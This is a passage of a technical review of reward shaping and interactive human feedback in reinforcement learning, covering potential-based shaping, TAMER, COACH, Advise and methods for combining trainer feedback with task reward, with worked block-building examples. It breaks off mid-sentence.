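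In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the learner's current estimate of the optimal value function, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. Ng and colleagues had suggested that the optimal value function itself would make a good potential, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that tabular learning still converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005.

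They then tested values of η from 0.5 to 10, well outside the proven range, on 40 Atari games, with five runs for each setting. With the best value for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling in five of them, and got worse in six. Choosing the best of six settings for each game somewhat overstates the improvement. The median score over all the games rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

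Bootstrapped shaping doesn't help much with the first success in a building task. If the estimates start at zero, the potential stays at zero everywhere until an attempt earns a reward.

### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice about actions than to score states. A builder might say "put the next block on the left support" without being able to rate every half-built bridge. But if such advice is used directly as a potential, the learner can get no shaping reward for following it. For example, if the advised actions in two successive states both have a score of 1, the difference between them is zero (ignoring discounting).

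In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice automatically. The designer writes it as an ordinary reward, A(s, a), with no restrictions on its form. While the learner trains, it also learns a second value function Φ(s, a), whose reward is −A. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

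on average, where a′ is the next action. Rearranged, this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward has the form of a potential difference, and on average it equals the advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in the far corner, using advice to move right or down. When they added the advice directly to the task reward, the learner got worse over time because it found a loop that earned reward without reaching the goal. With the converted advice, it learned much faster than with no advice. The method also did better than four alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

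This result is suspicious because if the converted reward eventually equals the advice on average, it should bias the learner in the same way as the raw advice. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers the estimates for different actions by different amounts. To recover the best policy for the task, the learner must add the current potential, Φₜ, back to its estimates before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had concluded that it should add the initial potential, Φ₀, which is correct only for the first step of training. They set Φ₀ to zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

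The original experiments had used only good advice, which hid the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid by rewarding moves away from the goal. The converted advice kept the learner from finding the best route, even when they increased its exploration. Adding the current potential fixed this, but with good advice the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Because Φ is trained on the negative of the advice, positive advice makes it more and more negative. The potential that the learner adds back is then lower than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the advised action.

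Their repair, called policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the task reward alone. The learner keeps one value function for the task and another for the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches zero. After that, the learner uses only the task reward, so bad advice can delay it but can't permanently change its goal. In the small grid, this learner found the best route even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than a learner without advice on both the large grid and the pole-balancing task.

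The designer still has to decide how quickly the advice should fade. Behboudian and colleagues tuned this to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 attempts when the advice was bad and after about 50 when it was good. The choice is harder for a designer who doesn't know how good a trainer's advice is.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem allows any potential, including a harmful one. For example, if the potential were minus the fraction of the tower built, every correct block would lower the score. The best policy would still be to finish the tower, but a learner that started with all its estimates at zero would avoid the correct blocks at first. It would have to overcome the shaping by exploring, which is hard in a long building task.

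A good potential resembles the value function. Ng and colleagues estimated the value function for a grid-world from the distance to the goal, allowing for the one move in five that went in a random direction. In another test, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, much as a builder must place blocks in order. For this estimate, they multiplied the number of steps in the whole task by the share of sub-goals that remained. These potentials substantially reduced learning time, as did cruder versions.

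Even with a perfect potential, a learner may fail to find the best route if its initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The best actions then have a shaped reward of exactly zero, and all the others have less. When the learner's estimates started at 1 or at −1, it failed to find the best route within 100,000 steps. With estimates starting at 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the learner had to try them all repeatedly. With estimates starting at −1, the first action it tried usually looked better than the rest, so it kept choosing that action. An initial value of 0 worked quickly, and 0.01 worked best.

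Designers can also fix such a mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In theory, this doesn't change the best policy, but in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, learners succeeded only with certain constants. They tried three initial values and several constants for tabular learners on a grid with a reward only at the goal, and only the matching constant led to the best route within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, where a neural network learns to rock a car up a hill, only two of the constants they tried led to reliable solutions.

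The size of the potential also matters. In the four-block example, the last placement earns 1 from the task and loses 0.75 from the shaping. Doubling the potential would increase that loss to 1.5, leaving a net reward of −0.5, so finishing would at first look worse than actions the learner had never tried. Müller and Kudenko showed that when the learner's estimates start at zero, the potential should stay between zero and the reward for success.

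In long structures, a small step forward can also earn a negative shaping reward. Suppose a bridge has twenty blocks, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is again the fraction built. The tenth correct block earns a shaping reward of zero, and every later one earns a negative one, because discounting takes away more than the new block adds. A wrong block earns even less, but the learner has to try the alternatives to find that out. Müller and Kudenko suggest a potential that grows exponentially with progress. With their base of 32, each block multiplies the potential by about 1.19, which is enough to offset the discount, so every correct block before the last earns a positive reward.

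Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, measured the effect on a much larger problem. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and tested extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a certain height and moving its legs symmetrically. One version received these rewards directly at every step, another received them as potential differences, and a third didn't receive them. Over ten training runs of each, all three performed about equally well, and the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct rewards and 2.03 without shaping.

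The clearest difference appeared when they varied the weights of the extra rewards between a tenth and ten times their original values. The potential-based learners were much less sensitive to these changes. When the direct rewards were large, the robot ran less well in order to collect them. This effect was strongest with the reward for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways. For designers who would otherwise spend days tuning weights, the lower sensitivity may matter more than faster learning.

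Jeon and colleagues had to give up the strict guarantee to get these results. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the return. In the four-block example, a similar change would make the loop from one block to two and back earn 0.025 instead of losing 0.0475. That is far too little to make looping better than finishing, but the protection against loops is no longer exact.

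The robot also had a dense task reward for moving at the right speed, so it needed shaping less than a learner rewarded only for a finished tower would. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) reported a larger gain in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*. They built a potential from the positions of people's body parts in running videos, and after 12 hours of training their simulated runner was twice as fast as the baseline. Jeon and colleagues note that such gains depend heavily on the quality of the reference movements.

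The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good policy if training stops early. In the four-block example, a policy that places three blocks and then waits collects about 0.55 in its first three steps. Each step of waiting then gives a reward of −0.075, and in the long run the total falls to zero. A learner that hasn't yet discovered those later penalties may rate this policy highly. If training stops at that point, the robot will place only three of the four blocks, even though the shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

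Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged also leaves in place any mistakes in the task reward, such as counting a bridge as a success when it can carry only its own weight. The village house in Minecraft has no written task reward, so there is no best policy for the shaping to preserve.

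## Learning from a trainer's praise and criticism

Potential-based shaping still needs a formula that scores half-built structures. A trainer can replace the formula by watching the learner and pressing one key for a good placement and another for a bad one. The designers then have to decide how the algorithm should interpret a key press. It can treat the press as a reward to collect, a score to predict, a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour, or evidence about which action is best. Some of these interpretations match the way people give feedback better than others.

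### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a method that uses no task reward. The learner fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

At each time step, the program adds up the trainer's key presses since the previous step to get a number, h, so several quick presses count as stronger approval than one.

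The program then has to work out which action the trainer was judging. If the learner acts less than once a second, it can assume the latest action. In faster tasks, the learner may act several times before the trainer can react, so TAMER spreads the signal over recent steps. It uses a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay, with zero probability below 0.2 seconds because people can't respond that quickly. The credit for a step is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For a step that started t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it, this is

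credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

In Mountain Car, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay in responding was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

The program next corrects its model. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the state and action by a weight and adds the results. After a key press, the weights w change as follows:

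w ← w + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]φ(s, a)

Here φ is the list of features and α is the learning rate. When the signal covers several steps, φ is the average of their features, weighted by credit. The bracket resembles the Q-learning correction but has no term for the next state. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, without any random exploration. In the running example, a disapproved block gets a lower score, so the learner tries a different one next time, if its features distinguish the six options. Knox and Stone point out that a learner needs another way to explore if the trainer doesn't know about some good actions.

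### Training a Tetris player

Tetris is the closest of Knox and Stone's tests to construction, because each action is the final placement of a falling piece. The program described a placement by how it changed the features of the board, after removing any completed lines. Nine people trained a learner, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program. They practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third.

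By the third game, the TAMER learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. An earlier reinforcement learning method by Ramon and Driessens cleared about 5 lines at that point and reached 50 after 120 games. Other methods made no progress in their first 100 games or more but eventually played far better. One that evolved its policy reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further.

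In Mountain Car, learners trained by nineteen people did better on average than a standard algorithm for the first five attempts and about equally well after that. Learners trained by the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the algorithm. Feedback gave learners a quick start in both Mountain Car and Tetris, but it did not produce the best final performance in Tetris.

TAMER gives credit only to the last few moments before the trainer presses a key, so it depends on the trainer noticing mistakes early. This is easier in Tetris than in arch building. Tetris pieces land exactly where the learner puts them and never fall over later, so an experienced player can see at once whether a placement leaves an awkward gap. In the arch-building study by Vallat and colleagues, a bad placement might not show until several more blocks had been placed. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour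 or delayed results for future work.

### Positive circuits

TAMER learns from praise but doesn't try to collect as much of it as possible. In 2009, Knox and Stone argued that each of the trainer's key presses is "a direct label" on recent behaviour. The trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the learner only needs to compare the labels.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone checked records from 46 trainers, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more praise than criticism.

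Generous praise can create reward loops, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", if the learner adds up future praise. For example, if a trainer gives +1 for each correct block and ignores removals, removing and replacing one block forever is worth about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. The trainer would have to press the key about fifty times for the last block to make it worth placing. A TAMER learner finishes the tower because it only compares +1 for placing the last block with 0 for removing one.

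Most earlier systems that learned from human feedback had also discounted the future heavily, usually with factors between 0.7 and 0.9, but nobody had explained the pattern. One apparent exception used a factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was still discounted to about 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone first tested the explanation by using each of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers' approval models as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. With a discount factor of 1, all nineteen models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, eighteen did. The learners that failed the task generally collected more predicted praise than those that succeeded. However, these trainers had worked with a short-sighted learner and might have pressed the keys differently with a far-sighted one.

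The second experiment removed this problem by letting people train learners with different discount factors. Each of 42 online trainers taught a simulated robot to reach a goal in a 30-cell maze. Success became less common as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Afterwards, the trainers' models contained at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 cases (83%).

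Some trainers adapted. When the discount factor was 0.99 or 1, most gave more criticism than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group said that only the punishment key had worked. People can therefore learn to train a far-sighted learner, but they have to give up their natural habit of praising more than they criticize.

### Making the task continue

A learner that ignores future rewards can copy the trainer's opinion of each step, but it can't use praise for reaching the goal to work out a new route there. The trainer therefore has to supervise every decision.

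Knox and Stone (2014) tried to avoid this problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They changed the maze so that the robot returned to the start when it reached the goal, and the learning algorithm treated the task as continuing. In construction, the equivalent would be to clear the site after each finished tower and count praise for the next tower as part of the same attempt.

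This should help because a generous trainer adds a roughly constant amount, c, to the reward for every step. If the task never ends, c adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. If finishing ends the task, policies that finish sooner collect fewer of these bonuses.

The experiment had 107 trainers. Performance was now about equally good for all discount factors below 1, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone then placed an obstacle on the best route and gave the learners no further training. Of the 19 learners successfully trained with a factor of 0.99, nine still reached the goal. None of those trained with a factor below 0.9 did. The learners with high discount factors had apparently learned something about the goal as well as the steps leading to it.

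The maze was so small that the program could update every cell's value estimate about 40 times per step. That isn't possible in a building task with a huge number of possible half-built structures. Knox and Stone therefore tried an algorithm that mostly updated states near the learner's current position, using a discount factor of 0.99. With this algorithm, the learner took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the original. They suspect praise was again the cause. All estimates started at zero, so praise made the familiar part of the maze look better than the unexplored part.

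Constant criticism would also remove positive circuits, because every extra step would reduce the total reward, but it only works if every way the task can end is a success. In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. With constant criticism, the best policy would be to fall into the pit as soon as possible, much as Vallat's penalty for each action sometimes taught a bridge-building learner to make its structure collapse. Among the 59 trainers, those whose learner updated the whole maze and treated the task as continuing were again the most successful.

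Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use, since large tasks can't avoid the problem with local updates, but they thought far-sighted learning had more potential in the long run. Their evidence comes mostly from one small maze, so it is more useful for explaining why loops form than for choosing the best discount factor for building a bridge.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER needed a short list of features. In 2017, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues introduced *Deep TAMER*, which replaced the linear model with a neural network that worked from images. They tested it on the Atari game *Bowling* with nine trainers, who each gave feedback for 15 minutes.

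Fifteen minutes of key presses is very little data for a large network, so the program first learned to compress and reconstruct game images recorded during random play. The trainer's feedback then had to adjust only the network's later layers, which turned the compressed image into a predicted approval score for each action. The program also stored past feedback and trained on it repeatedly. It treated each signal as feedback on actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, a much wider window than in Mountain Car.

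In *Bowling*, deep reinforcement learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Deep TAMER did better within minutes, and many trainers taught it to score higher than they could themselves, partly because people can often recognize a good throw without being able to make one. Trainers may also be able to judge a robot's work on a structure they couldn't build, though *Bowling* doesn't involve building anything that must stay up.

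### Feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER's model works best if the trainer has a stable opinion of each action. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so they chose a model that could keep adapting. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built this change in standards into the algorithm. They interpret a trainer's approval as meaning that an action was better than what the learner usually does.

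The mathematical version of this idea is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three possible placements have Q-values of 0, 0.5 and 1. When the learner nearly always chooses the worst, V is close to 0 and the middle placement has an advantage of about +0.5. Once it nearly always chooses the best, V is close to 1 and the middle placement has an advantage of about −0.5. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would first praise the middle placement and later criticize it. Praise for the best placement would fade as the learner adopted it, because its advantage would fall to zero.

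MacGlashan and colleagues called their algorithm COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the critic's estimate:

Δθ = α f ∇θ log π(a | s)

The parameters θ determine the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability of the action a that the learner took in state s. The gradient ∇θ log π is the direction in which changing θ increases this probability fastest. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them in the opposite direction, and silence leaves them unchanged.

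If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH is a standard policy-gradient algorithm and converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. It also converges if the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state. Uniformly generous feedback therefore doesn't bias COACH on average, although a learner that added up the same praise as reward could get stuck in a loop. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant called E-COACH. These proofs assume an ideal trainer, but a real one can only guess the learner's policy by watching it and usually has just a few keys for giving feedback.

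To test COACH, one of its designers trained a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1, and the program applied each signal to what the robot was doing 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gave some credit to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a record of past actions that fades over time. The trace lost half its strength in about half a second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to do so for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence at once.

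The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. These included following a ball and travelling back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. For one task, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a reward of +4 for the whole journey. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. A trainer could try something similar on a building task by guiding a robot through a few placements and then rewarding the entire sequence.

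TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer used many quick key presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, which set a high target for the predicted approval of staying still. A later single press, also meant as praise, lowered that target. Moving forward then had the higher predicted approval, so the robot moved. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes staying still more likely.

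The comparison favours COACH, because its co-designer was the only trainer and used the strategies it was designed for. The delay setting that accounts for the trainer's reaction time also has to be tuned separately for each task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in Minecraft, found that a delay of just over a second worked.

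### Feedback as evidence

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated each key press as a right-or-wrong answer from someone who sometimes makes mistakes. Their algorithm, Advise, doesn't convert the answer into a reward. It counts the approvals for action a in state s, subtracts the disapprovals, and calls the difference Δ. If the trainer's answers are correct with probability C, the probability that the action is a good one is

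P = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

This calculation assumes that every action is equally likely to be good or bad before the trainer responds, and that the trainer's mistakes are independent. If the trainer's accuracy is 0.8 and an action has received two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is good is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the trainer's accuracy is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however much feedback the trainer gives, because the trainer is only guessing.

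Each extra approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 in this example. Griffith and colleagues usually also assumed that only one action in each state is best, so evidence for one action counts against the others. If one of the six options in the running example has two net approvals and the other five have no feedback, its odds against each alternative are 16 to 1, so its probability of being best is 16/21, or about 0.76.

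Advise then combines this probability with the one the learner has estimated from the task reward, multiplying the two for each action and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are two placements, and the learner's own experience gives the first a probability of 0.2. Two net approvals of that placement, at an accuracy of 0.8, raise its probability to 0.8. In a sparse-reward task, the learner has almost no evidence of its own at first, so the trainer's answers decide most choices. As the learner gathers more evidence, it can overrule a mistaken trainer.

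Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, using a simulated trainer so they could control how often it gave feedback and how accurate it was. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matched a learner without feedback and 1 was the maximum possible. With constant, perfect feedback, Advise scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man* and 0.45 in *Frogger*, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in *Frogger*, but in *Pac-Man* it scored 0.13, behind two of the three alternatives.

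The learners that received feedback as an added reward sometimes got stuck in loops. In *Pac-Man*, the character moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached. Advise avoids this because repeated approvals only increase the algorithm's confidence in an action, without adding to the return.

The designer has to supply C, the estimate of the trainer's accuracy. In these tests, setting C to 0.55 for a trainer who was 80% accurate made the feedback almost useless. Setting it to 1 happened to speed up learning, but it can lead to a poor policy, especially if the trainer rarely responds. The simulated trainer also commented only on the latest action and made mistakes at random, whereas a person who misjudges the stability of a particular arch will probably misjudge it again.

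### How people give feedback

Thomaz and Breazeal published an experiment in 2008 in which 18 people trained a simulated cook. The cook's algorithm added their feedback to a task reward and used a discount factor of 0.75. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when the cook was usually at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8% of the signals were positive.

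According to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), people use the feedback keys not only to judge what a learner has done but also to encourage it or comment on what it might do next. A trainer who presses the approval key as a robot reaches for the right block may be thinking of the next placement, but an algorithm that applies feedback only to past actions will credit something the robot has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal found that giving people a separate button for encouragement made them less likely to use the feedback keys for it.

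Feedback also becomes less frequent over time. Isbell and colleagues studied this with Cobot, a program in the online text world LambdaMOO that learned from users' rewards and punishments. Cederborg and colleagues cite this work for the finding that people stop praising a learner once it seems to have mastered its task. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues for the same decline, and for evidence that treating human feedback as an ordinary reward often produces loops.

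An algorithm that adds up praise can treat a trainer's silence as a sign that its behaviour has become worse. The original TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring silence. In Knox and Stone's later maze experiments, however, the program updated its model at every step and counted silence as zero, so a trainer who stopped praising good moves would gradually lower those moves' scores. Silence does no harm in COACH or Advise, but neither learns from it.

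Fading praise fits the idea that people judge behaviour relative to the current policy, but trainers may also just get tired. To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

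After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (strong praise). The dog was programmed in advance to perform at its assigned level for two attempts and then, in all three groups, to take the "alright" route on the third. The first step of the third attempt was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
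|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. Fatigue can't explain this, because all the participants had trained for the same length of time. The result counts against any algorithm that assumes a trainer's opinion of each action stays fixed. TAMER may learn a high score for a mediocre placement and then have to unlearn it. Advise is slower to recover because it keeps all past feedback. If a trainer approves a clumsy placement three times while the learner is a beginner, it takes three disapprovals to return to even odds.

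The results don't fully match the advantage function either. When a dog repeats its usual detour, it does no better or worse than its current policy, so the advantage is zero, but participants clearly punished it. They also didn't punish the good dog's lapse significantly more than the alright dog's lack of progress. They seem to have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the shortest route they had seen. COACH can use such feedback, since criticism makes the detour less likely, but its convergence proof doesn't cover feedback of this kind.

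Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with feedback from 26 volunteers. The volunteers judged recorded *Pac-Man* games, and a learner then used their judgments while it played 1,000 games. The researchers assumed people were right 70% of the time. On two boards, learners averaged 426 and 354 points without feedback, and 462 and 413 with it. Learners did less well with feedback from a simulated trainer based on one winning strategy, averaging 444 and 372 points. The simulated trainer marked good moves as wrong whenever they differed from that strategy, while people accepted several ways of winning. This tolerance could be as valuable in construction, where many structures may meet the same targets.

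The volunteers stayed silent for 30% of the actions, and the quality of their feedback depended on how they thought the learner would interpret silence. When Cederborg and colleagues told them the learner would take silence as approval, the scores dropped to 447 and 371. When they said the learner would take it as a sign that it could have done better, the scores stayed close to the original ones, at 459 and 410. All of this feedback came from fixed recordings, so the volunteers could not raise their standards as the learner improved, the habit most likely to cause trouble for Advise.

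What the learner displays can also influence the trainer. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied how a learner could get more and better feedback from people. Knox and Stone report that showing trainers either the learner's confidence in its actions or a summary of its past performance changed how much feedback they gave and how well the learner did. A robot builder could similarly show which placements it is unsure about, so the trainer knows where a key press would help most.

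## Combining a trainer's signal with the reward for finished work

Learners trained only on praise improved quickly in Tetris, but algorithms that used the game's score eventually played far better. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described a trainer's feedback as "rich yet flawed" and the task reward as "poor yet flawless". When a learner is building an arch, a trainer can approve a block seconds after it is placed, but may approve one that later brings the arch down. The task reward accounts for the collapse, but only comes at the end.

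Knox and Stone expected that combining the trainer's signal with the task's reward would help most when a learner must explore for a long time before any reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Their main example was a task with a complicated route to the goal and no reward until the learner gets there, which is also the case when building a tower.

### Four ways to add the trainer's opinion

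In the 2010 experiments, the trainer had already finished and left behind a TAMER model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts approval for each action. A new learner then practised with the task reward and could consult this model. It used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates with the value of the next action it actually takes, instead of the best one available. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of bringing in the model, and four worked well:

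| Method | Rule | Where the trainer's opinion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R + βĤ replaces R | The reward |
| Q augmentation | Q + βĤ replaces Q everywhere | Value updates and choices |
| Action biasing | Q + βĤ replaces Q only during choices | Choices |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ | Choices |

The weight β sets the trainer's influence. Except in Q augmentation, β shrank by 2% after every attempt, halving about every 34 attempts, so the task reward eventually had more influence than the trainer's signal.

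Knox and Stone tested the combinations on Mountain Car, where the learner loses 1 point for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill. They used two approval models, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of the nineteen in their earlier study. Over 500 attempts, action biasing earned the most reward with both models, followed by control sharing. With the best trainer's model, only these two methods earned more in total than a learner that acted on the model alone. Most of the combinations that had beaten learners without a trainer were still ahead after those learners got another 500 attempts, so the benefit went beyond a faster start.

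One of the less successful methods used the model of the trainer's approval as a potential function, scoring each state by the highest approval predicted for any action there. It had little effect, perhaps because trainers mostly judge which action is best in a given state, not which states are better. If a trainer gives +1 for every correct block, the best action scores 1 whether the site is empty or has nine blocks standing. The potential is the same in both states, so it gives the learner no credit for progress.

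Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the comparison with the four successful methods and added Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task. They also tried a range of weights, because a designer usually can't test many before choosing one. In both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat the learner without a trainer and the learner that followed only the trainer's model, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. Q augmentation came next. Reward shaping made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even with the best weight they tried.

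### Why steering disturbs the goal less

Methods tended to do better when they changed the learner's choices directly than when they changed its value updates. The four-block example shows why. Suppose the trainer's model predicts 1 for each correct block and 0 for everything else, including removals, and β is 0.5. With reward shaping, the learner receives 0.5 for every correct placement. As before, it can earn more by placing and removing the first block forever than by finishing the tower.

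With action biasing, all the value estimates start at zero, so the correct block scores 0.5 and the alternatives score 0. The learner places four correct blocks in a row and receives the task reward on its first attempt, unless a random action interrupts it. The praise never enters the value estimates, so placing and removing the same block doesn't raise them. Behboudian and colleagues' policy invariant explicit shaping also keeps advice separate from the value estimates.

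Suppose the trainer is wrong about one placement. The model scores the wrong block 1 and the right block 0, while the learner has found through an occasional random action that the right block is worth 0.9 and the wrong one nothing. If β starts at 1, it falls below 0.9 after six attempts, and the learner then chooses the right block despite the trainer's signal. With reward shaping, β also fades, but the value estimates contain the earlier praise until the learner has corrected them. Steering can still slow learning a lot in a long task, because a learner guided towards the wrong block may rarely try the right one.

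Starting estimates matter here, as they do with potentials. In Mountain Car, a starting estimate of zero is too high for every action, and trying an action lowers its estimate. Guidance towards good actions therefore made them look worse at first than the untried bad ones. Knox and Stone got better results from nearly every combination when they started the estimates at about −120. A tower-building task with a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't have this problem if estimates start at zero, but a penalty for every block, like the one in Vallat's bridge simulator, could create it.

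### When the trainer makes mistakes

Steering depends more directly on the trainer being correct. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same four methods with simulated trainers whose accuracy they could control. In Cart Pole, where the only choices are left and right, a trainer who was correct half the time made every method far worse than learning without a trainer, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 51% accuracy, reward shaping did slightly better than learning without a trainer. Yu and colleagues concluded that action biasing and control sharing do far worse than the other two methods when the trainer is prone to errors.

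That conclusion mostly concerns trainers who are close to guessing. In *Pac-Man*, which has four moves, a trainer who commented on every step and was right 55% of the time still helped the two steering methods, while reward shaping and Q augmentation did no better than learning alone. With four options, 55% accuracy is much more informative than with two. Reward shaping is also sensitive to the size of the signal. When Yu and colleagues made each approval or disapproval in Cart Pole worth 100 points instead of 10, reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse, even though the trainer made few errors.

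Because a designer may not know how accurate a trainer will be, Yu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses one of the four methods for each attempt, favouring those that have recently led to high task reward. After each attempt, it also updates the scores of the methods it didn't use, according to how likely each was to have taken the same actions.

Ten volunteers trained learners with this algorithm and with each method alone, in runs of 1 to 1.5 hours. In *Pac-Man*, the adaptive algorithm did best, and the steering methods generally beat the other two. The adaptive algorithm chose action biasing most often until the learner's performance levelled off. In Cart Pole, each single method was only slightly better than learning without a trainer, probably because the continuous movement was hard for people to judge. Volunteers helped most when they gave most of their advice at the start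 of training.

### Paying only for confident predictions

Adding feedback to the reward is still attractive because it works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The difficulty is that a model of the trainer also makes predictions for situations the trainer has never judged. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by ignoring predictions that the model was unsure about.

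The trainer watches recordings of the learner's earlier attempts, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good, bad, or "cannot tell". A neural network learns from these marks. Its early layers feed twenty outputs, ten that predict the best action and ten that predict whether a state is good. Each output trains on a different random sample of the feedback, so the outputs are likely to disagree about situations unlike any the trainer has marked. The program averages their predictions and calculates its confidence as 1 minus their standard deviation.

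The learner's reward is then

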